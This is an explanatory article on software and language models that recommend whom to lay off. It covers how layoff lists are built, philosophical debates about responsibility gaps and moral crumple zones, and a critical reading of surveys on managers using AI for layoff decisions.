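# AI systems recommending layoffs and who bears responsibility for the cuts

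## How a layoff list is made and where software enters

A layoff is a dismissal for the employer's business reasons rather than the employee's misconduct. The British word is redundancy, and Americans call a planned layoff of a whole group a reduction in force, or RIF. Employers have long used seniority lists, appraisal files and spreadsheets to choose who goes, and some now also have software that scores and ranks their staff. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also produce an assessment of an employee from their reviews. Here, "selection tool" means any software, from a spreadsheet formula to a language model, whose scores, ranks or advice help decide who loses a job.

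Michael Ioffe, who runs the software company Arist, predicted that AI agents could recommend layoffs within years while executives keep the final decision, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Is Coming for More Than Your Job* (2026). A vendor's forecast is weak evidence, but the arrangement he describes raises the question of who is responsible when the software's advice is bad. The same question applies to much older tools, and the answer depends largely on which of the many parts of a layoff the software handled.

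### From a budget target to a notice

*Making Workforce Reduction Decisions*, a guide from Visier, a company that sells workforce analytics, says layoffs usually start when the finance department names a figure. Human resources (HR) then works backwards from it, with "a target, not a rationale". Law firms such as Fisher Phillips advise employers to form a team at this point to settle the scope, budget and timing.

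At this stage, software calculates the effects of possible cuts. In July 2026, Workday, a large supplier of HR systems, added a feature that lets managers try out cuts without changing live records. They can "close" a position and see how much headcount and cost fall, according to Workday's release note, *Org Design and Scenario Modeling*. If somebody holds the position, the software displays a warning that closing it will remove the worker. The feature doesn't rank employees, but a filled position can easily be traced to the person who holds it, and the feature also links the plan to the system that carries it out.

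Next the employer defines the group of employees at risk. British official guidance, Acas' *Step 5*, calls this group the selection pool and recommends putting all the same or similar roles into it. The American term is "decisional unit". EEOC's *Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*, a guide from the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, gives two examples. If an employer must cut 10 percent of the workforce at a facility, the whole facility is the unit. If it must cut 15 jobs and considers only its accounting department, that department is the unit. The choice of group matters because employees are ranked against others in it, so the same accountant may be safe in one pool and near the bottom of another.

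The employer then chooses the selection criteria. SHRM, the professional association for HR staff, listed three main methods in a 2019 article: "last in, first out", performance reviews, and forced ranking, in which managers put everyone in order. Of the lawyers in the article, Molly Batsch favoured criteria that stand up in court, such as seniority or sales figures, while David Froiland objected that such measures often miss the skills a business will need after the cut. George Azadian, in Human Resources Director's *A layoff selection score needs an explanation someone can review* (2026), warns that a selection is harder to explain when the employer picks the people first and builds criteria around them. Software that updates the ranking whenever someone changes a criterion's weight makes it easy to adjust the criteria until they select those people.

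Scoring employees for layoffs requires judgement about how much weight to give each criterion. The Acas guide includes a sample scale with up to 15 points each for performance and skills, and up to 5 each for disciplinary record and attendance. Suppose two employees have equal skills (12 points) and clean disciplinary records (5). One meets all objectives (9) but has above-average absence (2). The other meets only some objectives (6) but has never missed a day (5). Both score 28. If the weight of attendance is doubled, the better performer falls behind, 30 to 33, without either employee being reassessed.

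The input data can also mislead without anyone noticing. Azadian imagines a customer support worker near the bottom of a list. The worker's attendance figure includes legally protected leave, and the count of resolved tickets ignores how hard the tickets were. Azadian adds that treating an empty cell as zero is "a substantive decision", even when the spreadsheet does it by default.

Before anyone signs, a careful employer tests the draft list for discrimination. The test looks for disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on a protected group and the job does not justify it. Matt Cammardella of the law firm Jackson Lewis calls the test "just a comparison of selection rates between two different groups". In a sample form with invented figures in the EEOC guide, the employer selects six of the eight bookkeepers who are 45 and three of the fourteen who are 25 or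 28. If the nine were chosen at random, six or more would come from the older group only about 2 percent of the time. According to *Workforce Reductions and Statistics* (Amin, King and colleagues, 2020), courts usually call a disparity statistically significant when chance would produce it no more than 5 percent of the time.

A layoff list can pass a check for bias in each department and still fail one across the whole company. If twenty departments, each half women, each lay off two women and one man, no single department looks unusual. Together, though, they have cut 40 women and 20 men, and chance would produce a total that lopsided less than 2 percent of the time. Software can run such comparisons in seconds at every level of the company. *When RIF Selections Go Wrong* (Smith, 2019) notes that an employer with a bad result may have to rework the list. The employer can do that by fixing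 a faulty criterion or by swapping names until the test passes, which leaves the faulty criterion in place.

Approval and notice are mostly paperwork, and software does much of it. SHRM's *CoreTeam* listing describes a layoff product that records justifications, routes the list through approvals and generates the letters. US federal law requires most employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 calendar days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, according to the US Department of Labor's *Plant Closings and Layoffs*. An employer that offers a group of employees severance money in return for giving up age discrimination claims must give them 45 days to consider the offer and disclose the decisional unit, the eligibility factors, and the job titles and ages of those it did and did not select. The EEOC's list of required disclosures does not include individual scores. In Britain, Acas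 advises employers to offer an appeal, heard where possible by a senior person who had no part in the decision.

### Fixed rules, statistical scores and language models

Selection tools differ most in how well a person can trace a rank back to the data. A fixed-rule tool applies a formula that people wrote beforehand. Examples include the Acas scale and the retention register, the ranked list that US federal agencies must use in a reduction in force. Such a formula can be unfair, but anyone with the inputs can redo the calculation by hand, and an employee can identify which part of it lowered their rank.

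A statistical score comes from a model fitted to past records, for instance to find which traits go with high performance or with resignation. Brian Westfall, an analyst at the software review site Capterra, told Marketplace that a layoff algorithm might draw on skills, performance, salary or "flight risk", the predicted chance that someone will quit, and then recommend particular employees for layoff. *AI is starting to pick who gets laid off*, Verma's early 2023 report in the Washington Post, includes Westfall's example of how this goes wrong. If a company has a discrimination problem and people of colour leave it at higher rates, a model that captures the pattern but not the cause will rate nonwhite employees as more likely to quit, and so put more of them on the list.

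These scores can also be used for purposes other than the ones they were made for. Joseph Fuller of Harvard's business school told Verma that the skills databases firms use to match people to projects can serve in layoffs too. Visier recommends using resignation forecasts to find good people and persuade them to stay, nearly the opposite of the use Westfall feared. At least one vendor, Careerminds, tells customers on its *Workforce Intelligence* page that they cannot use the product to decide whom to make redundant, since it holds no performance or conduct data. But the product scores every employee against every position, and the notice would do little to stop a manager who has a quota of cuts to meet.

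Language models take in text such as reviews, messages or a manager's complaint. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, recounts reports about DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. In early 2025, DOGE ordered federal workers to account for their time by email, and it reportedly intended to feed the replies into a language model to determine whether each worker was necessary. A manager can also informally ask a chatbot whom to lay off, and Fortune (2025) raised concerns about this kind of "freeform" use.

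A manager who uses a chatbot doesn't have to set criteria in advance, and there are no scores to inspect afterwards. The manager can ask the model for its reasons, but the reply is also generated text and may not match what produced the recommendation. The written record is also incomplete. *Can you trust AI with your next pay raise?* (Bove, 2026) quotes the Cornell professor John Hausknecht, who distinguishes what an employee produced, which automation captures fairly easily, from how the employee produced it. A language model might pick up the "how" from a well-written review, if a manager wrote one.

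### Why employers want these tools

*Workforce Realignment & Reductions in Force* (2023), a set of slides from the employment law firm Seyfarth Shaw, describes why such software appeals to employers. The employer defines its criteria once, and the tool applies them in the same way across a large pool of employees, at a scale and speed that managers with paper files could not match. Programmers can exclude protected characteristics such as race or age. The software may also match some displaced employees to open jobs.

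Layoff choices are also flawed when a company lacks good appraisal records. In that situation, the former HR executive Matt Angello told SHRM, "managers start picking those who look like them to stay".

The consistency argument has force, but a tool can be consistently wrong. In *RIFs in the Age of AI*, published in HR Daily Advisor, the lawyer Adam Bouka points out that a single flawed input or weight may affect an entire population, where it might once have spoiled only a few decisions. The promise to exclude protected traits is the weakest part of the case. Westfall's flight-risk score can do harm even without a column for race, because other facts about a person can stand in for it. Seyfarth Shaw's lawyers concede much of this themselves, warning that the data may be biased or incomplete and that an employer may be unable to explain the result in court.

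### From supplying data to deciding

An employer can give software a small or large part in choosing whom to lay off. The software may only supply data, such as attendance figures, for a manager to weigh. It may recommend names. It may produce a default list that stands unless somebody objects. Or it may make the decision with no person involved.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a similar scale for AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Its levels are defined by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A consultant hears from the agent before it settles on an option, while an approver confirms an option the agent has already picked. Feng and colleagues think approval suits large numbers of low-stakes choices, but they worry about "meaningless rubber stamping". They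 add that an agent held back only by a simple approval carries much the same risk as one that needs no approval. They also say the level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. An employer could therefore buy a very capable model and use it only to supply data.

Suppose a regional manager at a retail chain has 140 staff and must cut 12. On Thursday afternoon she receives a list with 12 names already ticked. Finance set the number, an HR analyst chose the criteria last year, and the software vendor decided how the tool treats missing reviews. The manager knows four of the people on the list, and one of them looks like a mistake. To untick that name, she must type a justification and tick another, probably that of someone she doesn't know, and the lawyers want the list by noon on Friday. She reads it twice and approves it. She could have refused, and the signature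 is hers. Yet the list reflects none of her own judgement about who should go, and neither the analyst nor the vendor saw the names.

Meaningful human review requires information, time and the authority to reject the advice, and this manager had only the authority. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the same pattern more generally, in which people who lack the time, context or skills for a decision may "rubber stamp" what the algorithm prepared. Some of this is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even against other evidence. But people may also follow the computer deliberately, to reduce their own share of responsibility.

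### Four senses of "responsible"

The tool was one cause of those 12 dismissals, along with the finance target, the analyst's criteria and the manager's click. Blame also requires that someone acted badly and could have done better. The manager may deserve some blame for approving a name she doubted, and whoever gave her one day to review 12 names may deserve more.

Someone also owes the employees an explanation, and that duty will probably fall to the manager, who is among the people least able to give one. Legal liability is separate and tends to fall on the employer, regardless of what any individual knew. "Don't try to pass the buck to the software," the employment lawyer Zack Bombatch warned in Verma's report. A company can therefore be liable for a dismissal for which no single employee deserves much blame. "The algorithm picked them" may correctly describe the cause, but it does not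 settle who is to blame, who owes an explanation or who is liable.

### AI as adviser and AI as the reason

AI can advise on whom to lay off, as described above, but companies also give it as the reason for layoffs. Salesforce's chief executive confirmed 4,000 layoffs in 2025 "because I need less heads" with AI, according to a CNBC headline cited in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026). The remark doesn't explain how Salesforce chose the 4,000 people, and a company could also use a language model to choose people for layoffs unrelated to AI.

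The stated reason for a layoff can also shift blame. An executive who points to the technology makes a choice about money sound like something outside the company's control. Critics call this "AI washing" when the claim is false or inflated. McEachran (2026) argues in *Why IT leaders need to be involved in layoff decision-making* that the people closest to the systems are better placed to determine what AI can really automate. Visier distinguishes companies that cut jobs because AI now does the work from those that cut jobs to pay for AI.

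## Arguments about who is responsible when software advises

When a layoff goes wrong, it is often easier to show that software contributed than to say who deserves the blame. Philosophers have debated this problem for more than twenty years, mostly using examples of machines that act by themselves, such as cars and weapons. A layoff selection tool only advises, and a person still approves the cuts, so their arguments need to be checked against layoff cases.

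In a hypothetical case, an insurer employs 400 claims handlers, and its operations director decides to cut 40 of them by the end of the quarter. The personnel department licenses a tool that predicts how many claims each handler will close next year, and decides to dismiss the 40 with the lowest predictions. An outside vendor built the tool from other insurers' records. The tool is a neural network, a model that stores what it has learned as many numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly.

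Marta is one of the 40. In the spring she moved to serious injury claims, which take far longer than ordinary ones, so she closes fewer claims. Her line manager rates her among the best handlers in the firm. He first sees the list on the afternoon before the meetings, along with a form for confirming his team's names that has no space for objections. He signs it, and the next morning he tells Marta that she has lost her job.

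### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a supposed case in which a machine contributes to a harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. The term comes from Andreas Matthias, who argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a result only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. An operator who uses an ordinary machine as its manual describes accepts responsibility for what it does, and the manufacturer is responsible for any defect. But a machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour. Matthias concludes that neither has enough control to be responsible for it.

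Matthias gives the example of an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and makes them miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had adjusted itself to the building's traffic in ways no one could foresee. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or accept some harms for which nobody is responsible.

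This argument applies only partly to selection tools. Matthias distinguishes systems built from explicit rules, which people can inspect and correct, from neural networks, whose contents people can only infer from behaviour. A points scale for layoffs therefore doesn't create the responsibility gap he describes. The insurer's model is opaque, but it doesn't keep learning while in use, and unlike the lift it took no action by itself. The argument applies to Marta's dismissal only if the human approval added no real control.

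Matthias considered having an expert verify every result but rejected the idea, because people often build such machines for places where no expert is available, such as a remote clinic without a pathologist. Marta's manager was available, but the firm didn't ask him until the list was final.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several gaps, and that systems which learn nothing can produce them too. They distinguish four:

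- A culpability gap opens when everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, so that nobody deserves blame.
- A moral accountability gap opens when people can't explain their own actions to each other. Marta's manager can't tell her why she scored low.
- A public accountability gap opens when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. It doesn't arise for a private insurer, but it would if a government agency ran the same layoff.
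- An active responsibility gap opens when the people who design or use a system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm, as when personnel staff treat the tool as a routine purchase.

A remedy for one of these gaps may do nothing for another. A printout of the main factors in each score might let the manager answer Marta's question, but it wouldn't show that anyone was at fault. The culpability gap also creates a practical problem, according to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, because people who can reliably escape blame have less reason to be careful.

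Matthias later put the problem in more political terms, arguing in a 2023 interview with The Irish Times that the remedy is to take on big technology firms such as Apple and Google, along with wealthy people who can afford to break any rule they like. His complaint there is about people who escape the rules, which is a different problem from machines that nobody can predict.

### Many hands

Blame was hard to assign in large organisations long before they used machine learning. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual answers are to blame whoever is at the top or the group as a whole. Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility, and he prefers to judge each person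 separately.

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets two tests for holding a person responsible for an outcome. The person's act or omission must be a cause of it, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson spends most of the paper showing that the familiar excuses, one of which is available to each of the insurer's staff, often fail.

The line manager can say that if he hadn't signed, somebody else would have. Thompson replies that this excuse would clear every replacement in turn, leaving nobody responsible. The personnel department can say it didn't know how the tool treated people on slow claims. Ignorance is an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent, and for Thompson it is enough that they should have known mistakes of that kind were probable, even if they didn't foresee the particular one. The director can say that costs had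 to fall and there was no choice. That usually means only that the director didn't choose the range of options, but still decided within it how many jobs to cut and how long to allow for checking the names.

Thompson's point about ignorance seriously weakens the case for a responsibility gap. Matthias's argument depends on whether anyone could predict the machine's specific behaviour. But a person who ranks 400 employees by a single number can foresee that some of them will be ranked wrongly, even if they can't predict that Marta will be one of them.

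Thompson concedes that even after everyone has taken their share of blame, the individual faults may look small beside the harm. At the insurer, 40 people are out of work, and the faults are a hurried signature and a poorly chosen measure. Under his remedy, "design responsibility", an organisation should ask who designed the faulty process or failed to repair it, then appoint independent, well-informed overseers who will answer for it in future. This would help the next group of employees more than it would help Marta. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, doubt that the gap between blame and harm is as large as Thompson supposes. They call such conclusions "too quick" and trace them mainly to faulty method.

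The vendor is in a different position, because it only supplied advice. *The Responsibility of Advisers* (Thompson, 2004) criticises the three main grounds for the common assumption that modern advisers to government bear no responsibility. These grounds concern causation, intention and role, and a software vendor could plead all three: the customer made the decision, the vendor meant only to help, and its job was to supply a product. Thompson confines his argument to one kind of adviser, but it applies fairly well to vendors. A vendor that knows its customers will use a score to dismiss people can't disclaim all responsibility for the dismissals.

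It also matters whether the list was advice or a command. Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* that "do this" can express either counsel or command, and that people confuse the two unless they consider who is speaking, to whom and on what occasion. The list was advice when it reached the personnel department, but it had become a command by the time it reached the line manager with no space for objections.

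### The moral crumple zone

A person in the line manager's position may take more blame than they deserve. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly the plane by hand. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor automated systems. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died. American news coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts, though not yet on this plane.

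Elish says a crumple zone differs from ordinary scapegoating because blaming the operator also protects the belief that the technology is faultless. Operators aren't always blamed, however. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the New York Times blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline, not the technician.

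Marta's manager meets half of the definition, since he had little control. He knew nothing about the model and couldn't change the list. Whether he also absorbs the blame depends on who assigns it. Marta may well resent him because he told her, but a court would look mainly to the employer. The insurer's interest differs from that of an aircraft maker, which needs the public to trust its automation. An employer may prefer to say that the software chose the names, which shifts the blame to the software and protects the director.

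The idea applies less well to managers with more power. If the manager had received the list a week earlier, with a working procedure for objections, and had signed without comment, he would have had control and failed to use it. Even as things were, he could have refused to sign. The risk to his own job considerably reduces his blame but probably doesn't remove it.

### The reply that there is no gap

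Opponents of the responsibility gap focus on the decision to rely on the machine rather than on its output. A person who knowingly chooses a tool, configures it and acts on its results can foresee that some results will be wrong, and can test the tool, limit its use or do without it. So that person is responsible for the wrong results, including those that nobody could have predicted individually. Matthias comes close to admitting this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning of the dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but it is close to the central issue when a company relies on software to recommend layoffs.

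Layoffs also differ from crashes in that the central harm is deliberate. The director intended 40 people to lose their jobs. Only Marta's inclusion among them can count as an accident, so any gap in responsibility applies only to the choice of names, not to the cuts themselves.

How well the reply works depends on what the insurer's staff could have found out. If the vendor warned customers in its manual not to compare handlers who do different kinds of claims, and the personnel department ignored the warning, the department is clearly at fault. If the vendor gave no warning because it never noticed the problem, the case for a responsibility gap is stronger. The director has never heard of Marta, the personnel staff can't see inside the model, and the vendor has never seen this insurer's records. Yet the personnel department could have shown the 40 names to their line managers before deciding,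 and one conversation would have exposed the mistake. The vendor could have asked whether all claims take equally long. Both could easily have prevented the error, which is a good reason to blame both.

Marta's colleague Tomas is a harder case. Suppose the insurer does everything properly the next time. It tests the tool, consults the managers and hears appeals, and Marta keeps her job. Tomas is still on the layoff list because the model gives him a low score for reasons nobody can identify. His manager has no firm view of him, and his appeal turns up nothing. But the prediction is wrong, and he would have been an excellent handler.

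The philosophers Simpson and Müller, as discussed by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, would accept that nobody is to blame for this. Bridges occasionally collapse through nobody's fault, and society tolerates this if engineers have made the risk to each person as low as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, because engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge involves and nobody has yet settled this for AI. The objection is weaker for layoffs than for self-driving cars, because employers already have a fair idea of what a careful selection involves, with or without software. Tomas's case probably leaves a small culpability gap, but an employer can appeal to that gap only if it was careful, and it may still owe Tomas an explanation or his job back.

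### Assigning responsibility role by role

The arguments so far place blame after the harm. Angelika Adensamer, Rita Gsenger and Lukas Daniel Klausner worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour on a method for assigning responsibility beforehand. *Computer Says No* (2021), their paper, starts from the principle that "Responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making." If an employer gives staff no means to understand or correct a system, it can't hold them responsible for the results. The three also warn of a "responsibility vacuum", in which an organisation never clearly assigns some duties to anyone.

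Their prototype, a web tool called VerA, takes an organisation through five blocks of questions:

1. Who is involved with the system?
2. Who has each task, from the decision to introduce the system to its development, use and evaluation?
3. Who must solve the problem and bear the consequences if something goes wrong, such as a missed target or incorrect use?
4. Who has the authority to halt the system, change how people use it or correct its data?
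5. Which channels exist for communication and complaints?

VerA then compares the answers and runs six checks for tasks nobody has, evaluators with a conflict of interest, people who answer for work that isn't theirs, responsibilities nobody holds, people with responsibility but no authority, and missing channels. At the insurer, four of the six checks find a problem.

| Question | The insurer's answer | Problem |
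|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the tool? | The personnel department, which also set it up and manages its data | The evaluator is judging its own work |
| Who answers for incorrect use? | The line manager, who signs the form | Only the personnel department can change how the firm uses the tool |
| Who handles complaints about personal data? | Nobody | A gap in responsibility |
| How can a line manager object to a name? | There is no procedure | A missing channel |

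Based on the table, the insurer could bring in an outside evaluator, name someone to handle complaints, and let line managers put a name on hold while the personnel department looks into it. These changes would also make the line manager more responsible. If he could have put Marta's name on hold and didn't bother, he would deserve a good part of the blame.

The method has gaps when applied to layoffs. It covers whether people have authority but not whether they have time, so the retail manager who had less than a day to review 12 names would pass the check. Its questions begin with the decision to introduce the system and don't include who chose the number 40. An employer could also fill in the form so that a junior person holds both the responsibility and a nominal power to object. Adensamer and colleagues planned to test the tool in case studies, but the pandemic prevented this, so they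 consulted academics and representatives of labour and industry instead. The checklist is sensible, but there is no evidence yet that it changes how organisations behave.

### When the adviser is usually right

The case for human review assumes that the reviewer can improve on the tool's advice, which gets harder to defend as the tools get better. Suppose a manager correctly judges whether a name belongs on the list 70 percent of the time, the tool does so 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the tool is right in about 79 percent of cases. If the tool's accuracy rises to 99 percent, it is right in about 98 percent of disagreements. A manager who only wants the correct names should then approve every list unchanged. But this manager would also approve a bad list, so the signature no longer shows that anybody considered the employees on it.

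Office procedures can also encourage people to accept software's recommendations. Adensamer and colleagues describe an algorithm that Austria's employment service commissioned for job placement. Caseworkers had to explain rejecting its suggestions but not accepting them, so disagreeing took time they could have spent with job seekers. Such a rule will seem more reasonable to an employer if the tool has a better record.

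The calculation leaves out what the manager knows about a particular case. A 70 percent average is little guide in Marta's case, because her manager knew exactly why her numbers had dropped. Adensamer and colleagues also cite a study of call workers who screened reports of child maltreatment with a tool that was accidentally producing faulty scores. The scores influenced the workers, but they made reasonable choices about which ones to overrule. Human approval can therefore still be useful while the reviewer has information the tool lacks. A more capable tool with access to case files and messages would have more of that information, and Matthias held that supervision becomes impossible once the machine has the informational advantage.

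Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) write in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that as AI takes on more management decisions, it may often be impossible to hold anyone accountable for the harmful ones, and people would lose an incentive to be cautious. This forecast relies partly on Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's argument about incentives.

The reply is that a tool can only be right about the question somebody chose for it. The prediction about Marta may have been accurate, since injury claims are slow and she probably would have closed fewer of them. It was still a bad reason to dismiss her, because counting closed claims ignores how difficult they are, and improving the model would not have fixed that mistake. Even a perfectly accurate model could not show that the insurer needed to cut 40 jobs rather than 25. As approval of individual names comes to mean less, the people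 who set the goal, the criteria and the number of cuts bear more of the responsibility.

Those people may be hard to find. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite research on public agencies where digital systems moved discretion from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, whose work outsiders rarely see. At the insurer, the measure that led to Marta's layoff may have been a default setting that nobody consciously chose. The reply works only if the organisation makes a particular person answer for each of these choices.

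The director could also ask a language model how many jobs to cut and by what criteria. The same argument about deferring to a good adviser would then apply to the director, but it is less persuasive there. A good record of forecasting costs doesn't settle how much 40 people's jobs should count against a higher profit, and the director, unlike the line manager, has the authority to reject the model's answer and can make time to question it. But the director doesn't know the staff. Only Marta's manager knew about the injury claims, so a director who has to answer for the list has good reason to ask him before it is final.

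## Surveys and press reports of employers using software to choose whom to lay off

The insurer and the retail chain in the earlier examples are invented. At least one real company has said publicly that it used software to choose whom to dismiss, and many managers say in surveys that they use AI for layoffs, but nobody has measured the practice well. The two best-known figures, 98 percent and 66 percent, come from a software review website and a company that helps people write résumés, and both show less than most headlines about them suggest.

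### Capterra's 98 percent

Capterra, the software review site, surveyed 300 US HR leaders in January 2023, when many companies expected a recession. Its press release, *Biased Algorithms May Fire You in the Next Recession*, reports that 98 percent would rely on software and algorithms "to reduce labor costs in a 2023 recession." The release doesn't include the survey question, but Verma reported the weaker finding that they would "at least somewhat" rely on such tools.

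The survey's wording was broad enough that almost any HR department could agree to it. The 98 percent would include an HR leader who planned to look at a payroll spreadsheet and then freeze hiring, as well as one who planned to let a model rank the staff. Respondents were also describing plans for a recession that didn't come. The Becker's Hospital Review headline, *98% of HR managers use AI to make layoff decisions*, replaced the plan with current practice, software with AI, and labour costs with layoffs. The article itself kept the words "at least somewhat".

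In the same Capterra survey, only 47 percent of the HR leaders were entirely comfortable making layoff decisions based on the software's recommendations, and half were completely confident that the recommendations would be unbiased. Thirty-five percent expected to rely mostly or solely on data, and 20 percent mostly or solely on gut instinct. Capterra analyst Brian Westfall told Marketplace that another 46 percent expected to rely on both equally. About two-thirds therefore expected instinct to count for at least as much as data.

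Verma mistakenly wrote that 70 percent of the HR managers called performance the most important factor in choosing whom to lay off. In Capterra's release, 70 percent is the share who use performance data at all, slightly below the 71 percent who use skills data.

Later in 2023, Capterra surveyed more than 1,300 workers and came to a very different conclusion, reported in *Capterra finds AI tools far from being commonplace in HR* (Knowles, 2023). This doesn't refute the first survey, because workers often don't know what their HR department uses. The Capterra survey had far less effect on the press than the first.

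### Resume Builder's 66 percent

Resume Builder, which sells an app for writing résumés, commissioned a survey of 1,342 US managers in June 2025 through the online polling platform Pollfish. The managers had to be at least 25 and have a degree, a household income of at least $75,000 and direct reports. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* says that 66 percent use AI "to determine" layoffs, but that figure covers only the managers who already use AI for decisions about their staff. The table works out what the published percentages mean for the whole sample. Its head counts are approximate because the percentages are rounded.

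| Group | Calculation | Managers | Share of all surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All managers surveyed | | 1,342 | 100% |
| Use AI at work | 65% of 1,342 | 872 | 65% |
| Use it for decisions about their staff | 94% of 872 | 820 | 61% |
| Use it to determine layoffs | 66% of 820 | 541 | 40% |
| Let AI decide without human input, often or always | 21% of 820 | 172 | 13% |

About 40 percent of managers therefore use AI for layoffs. The last row shows that about one in eight managers lets AI make the final decision, though it is the source of another popular claim, that one in five does. The answer covers any decision about staff, including raises and training plans, and the published results don't show how many of those 172 managers let AI decide a layoff.

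Fortune made clear that the 66 percent applied only to managers who rely on AI for choices about their staff, but several outlets omitted that qualification. Allwork.Space's *The Human Side Of Human Resources Appears To Be Fading* (2025) gives the figure as 66 percent "of managers" in its headline. Latin Times' *AI Is Guiding Layoffs for Most HR Teams* misidentified the managers as HR managers and reported that one in five lets AI decide who is laid off with no human oversight.

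Even 40 percent is hard to believe. For it to be true of managers in general, at least 40 percent of them must have had a say in a layoff, and most managers don't face one in a typical year. Some respondents may have meant that they would use AI if a layoff came. "Determine" is also vague, so a manager who asked a chatbot how much notice the law requires might have said yes. Resume Builder also sometimes mishandles its own numbers. One of its headings says that one in four managers has replaced staff with AI. But only 46 percent of those using AI to manage people had to assess whether AI could replace a position, and at most 43 percent of that group replaced the position. That is at most 20 percent of the managers who use AI to manage people, or 12 percent of all managers surveyed.

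Asked which AI tool they rely on most, 53 percent of the managers who use AI named ChatGPT, 29 percent Microsoft's Copilot, 16 percent Google's Gemini and 3 percent something else. The survey therefore mostly measured the use of general-purpose chatbots, and provides little evidence about the ranking software that HR departments buy. Only a third of the managers had received formal training in using AI ethically to manage people. *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), written by lawyers for Law and the Workplace, introduces the results with "If a recent survey is to be believed", but takes seriously the possibility that managers use AI for personnel decisions more than their employers realise.

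### Two surveys from 2026

A newer survey asks about layoffs in more detail, but its results are harder to generalize to all managers. ResumeTemplates.com's *3 in 5 Managers Use AI To Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026) reports a July 2026 Pollfish survey of 1,000 managers at US companies with more than 500 employees. It found that 59 percent use AI to help decide who gets laid off, and 24 percent do so often or all the time. The survey admitted only managers who already used AI to help make decisions about their staff, and ResumeTemplates.com doesn't say how many people it turned away. The 59 percent becomes 36 percent of all managers if 61 percent would have qualified, as in Resume Builder's sample, or 18 percent if only 30 percent would have. The trade publication HR Dive described the respondents as managers who use AI at work, which is a much larger group.

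In the same survey, 43 percent said they had let AI make a layoff decision with no human review at least occasionally, and 17 percent said they did so often or all the time. Among managers who were very confident in AI's layoff decisions, 80 percent let it run unsupervised at least occasionally, compared with 14 percent of those who were not very confident. ResumeTemplates.com counters that 91 percent would override a recommendation they disagreed with, but this is weak reassurance because managers can't disagree with a recommendation they haven't looked at.

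Some of the answers are alarming if true. Of the managers who use AI for layoffs, 31 percent (18 percent of the whole sample) said it uses frequent sick days or medical leave as a factor, and 14 percent (about 8 percent of the sample) said it uses age. ResumeTemplates.com describes the 18 percent as using AI "to target workers on sick leave", which overstates the answers. A careful employer might have the software use medical leave records to remove protected absences from the attendance figures. But it is unlikely that all of these managers meant that, so the survey is some evidence that managers give chatbots facts they shouldn't use.

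MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US HR employees, also run through Pollfish. The company seems to be connected to Resume Builder, since Resume Builder gives BOLD LLC as its address and MyPerfectResume's press contact uses a BOLD email account. Asked whether AI is used fairly in layoffs, 51 percent of respondents were confident that it is, 23 percent had doubts, and 26 percent said they don't use AI in layoff decisions.

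The other 74 percent do not necessarily use AI to choose whom to lay off, since people can have an opinion about its fairness without using it. The share who use it is probably lower, because only 52 percent said they use AI for workforce planning, a category that includes restructuring. It would be odd if far more employers used AI to pick people for layoffs than to plan the restructuring behind them.

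### Surveys with better samples

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed a representative sample of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey covered algorithmic management, meaning software that partly or fully automates a manager's tasks, and asked them about 15 specific tools rather than AI in general. OECD researchers published a summary of the results in 2025 as *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

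In the United States, 90 percent of the managers said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. These totals are high because the definition of algorithmic management is broad and includes any program that allocates shifts, whether or not it uses AI. Tools that evaluate workers were less common in Europe, at 35 percent, and in Japan, at 11 percent.

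The survey item closest to layoffs is software that sanctions poor performance. Across all six countries, 14 percent of managers said their firm had it, compared with 23 percent for software that rewards good performance. The American share is probably well above 14 percent, since US firms use tools of every type heavily. But the OECD doesn't say in its summary whether "sanction" includes dismissal, and a layoff is not a sanction anyway. A firm could use software for one and not the other. The survey also asked only about software that firms provide, so it would miss a manager's private use of ChatGPT.

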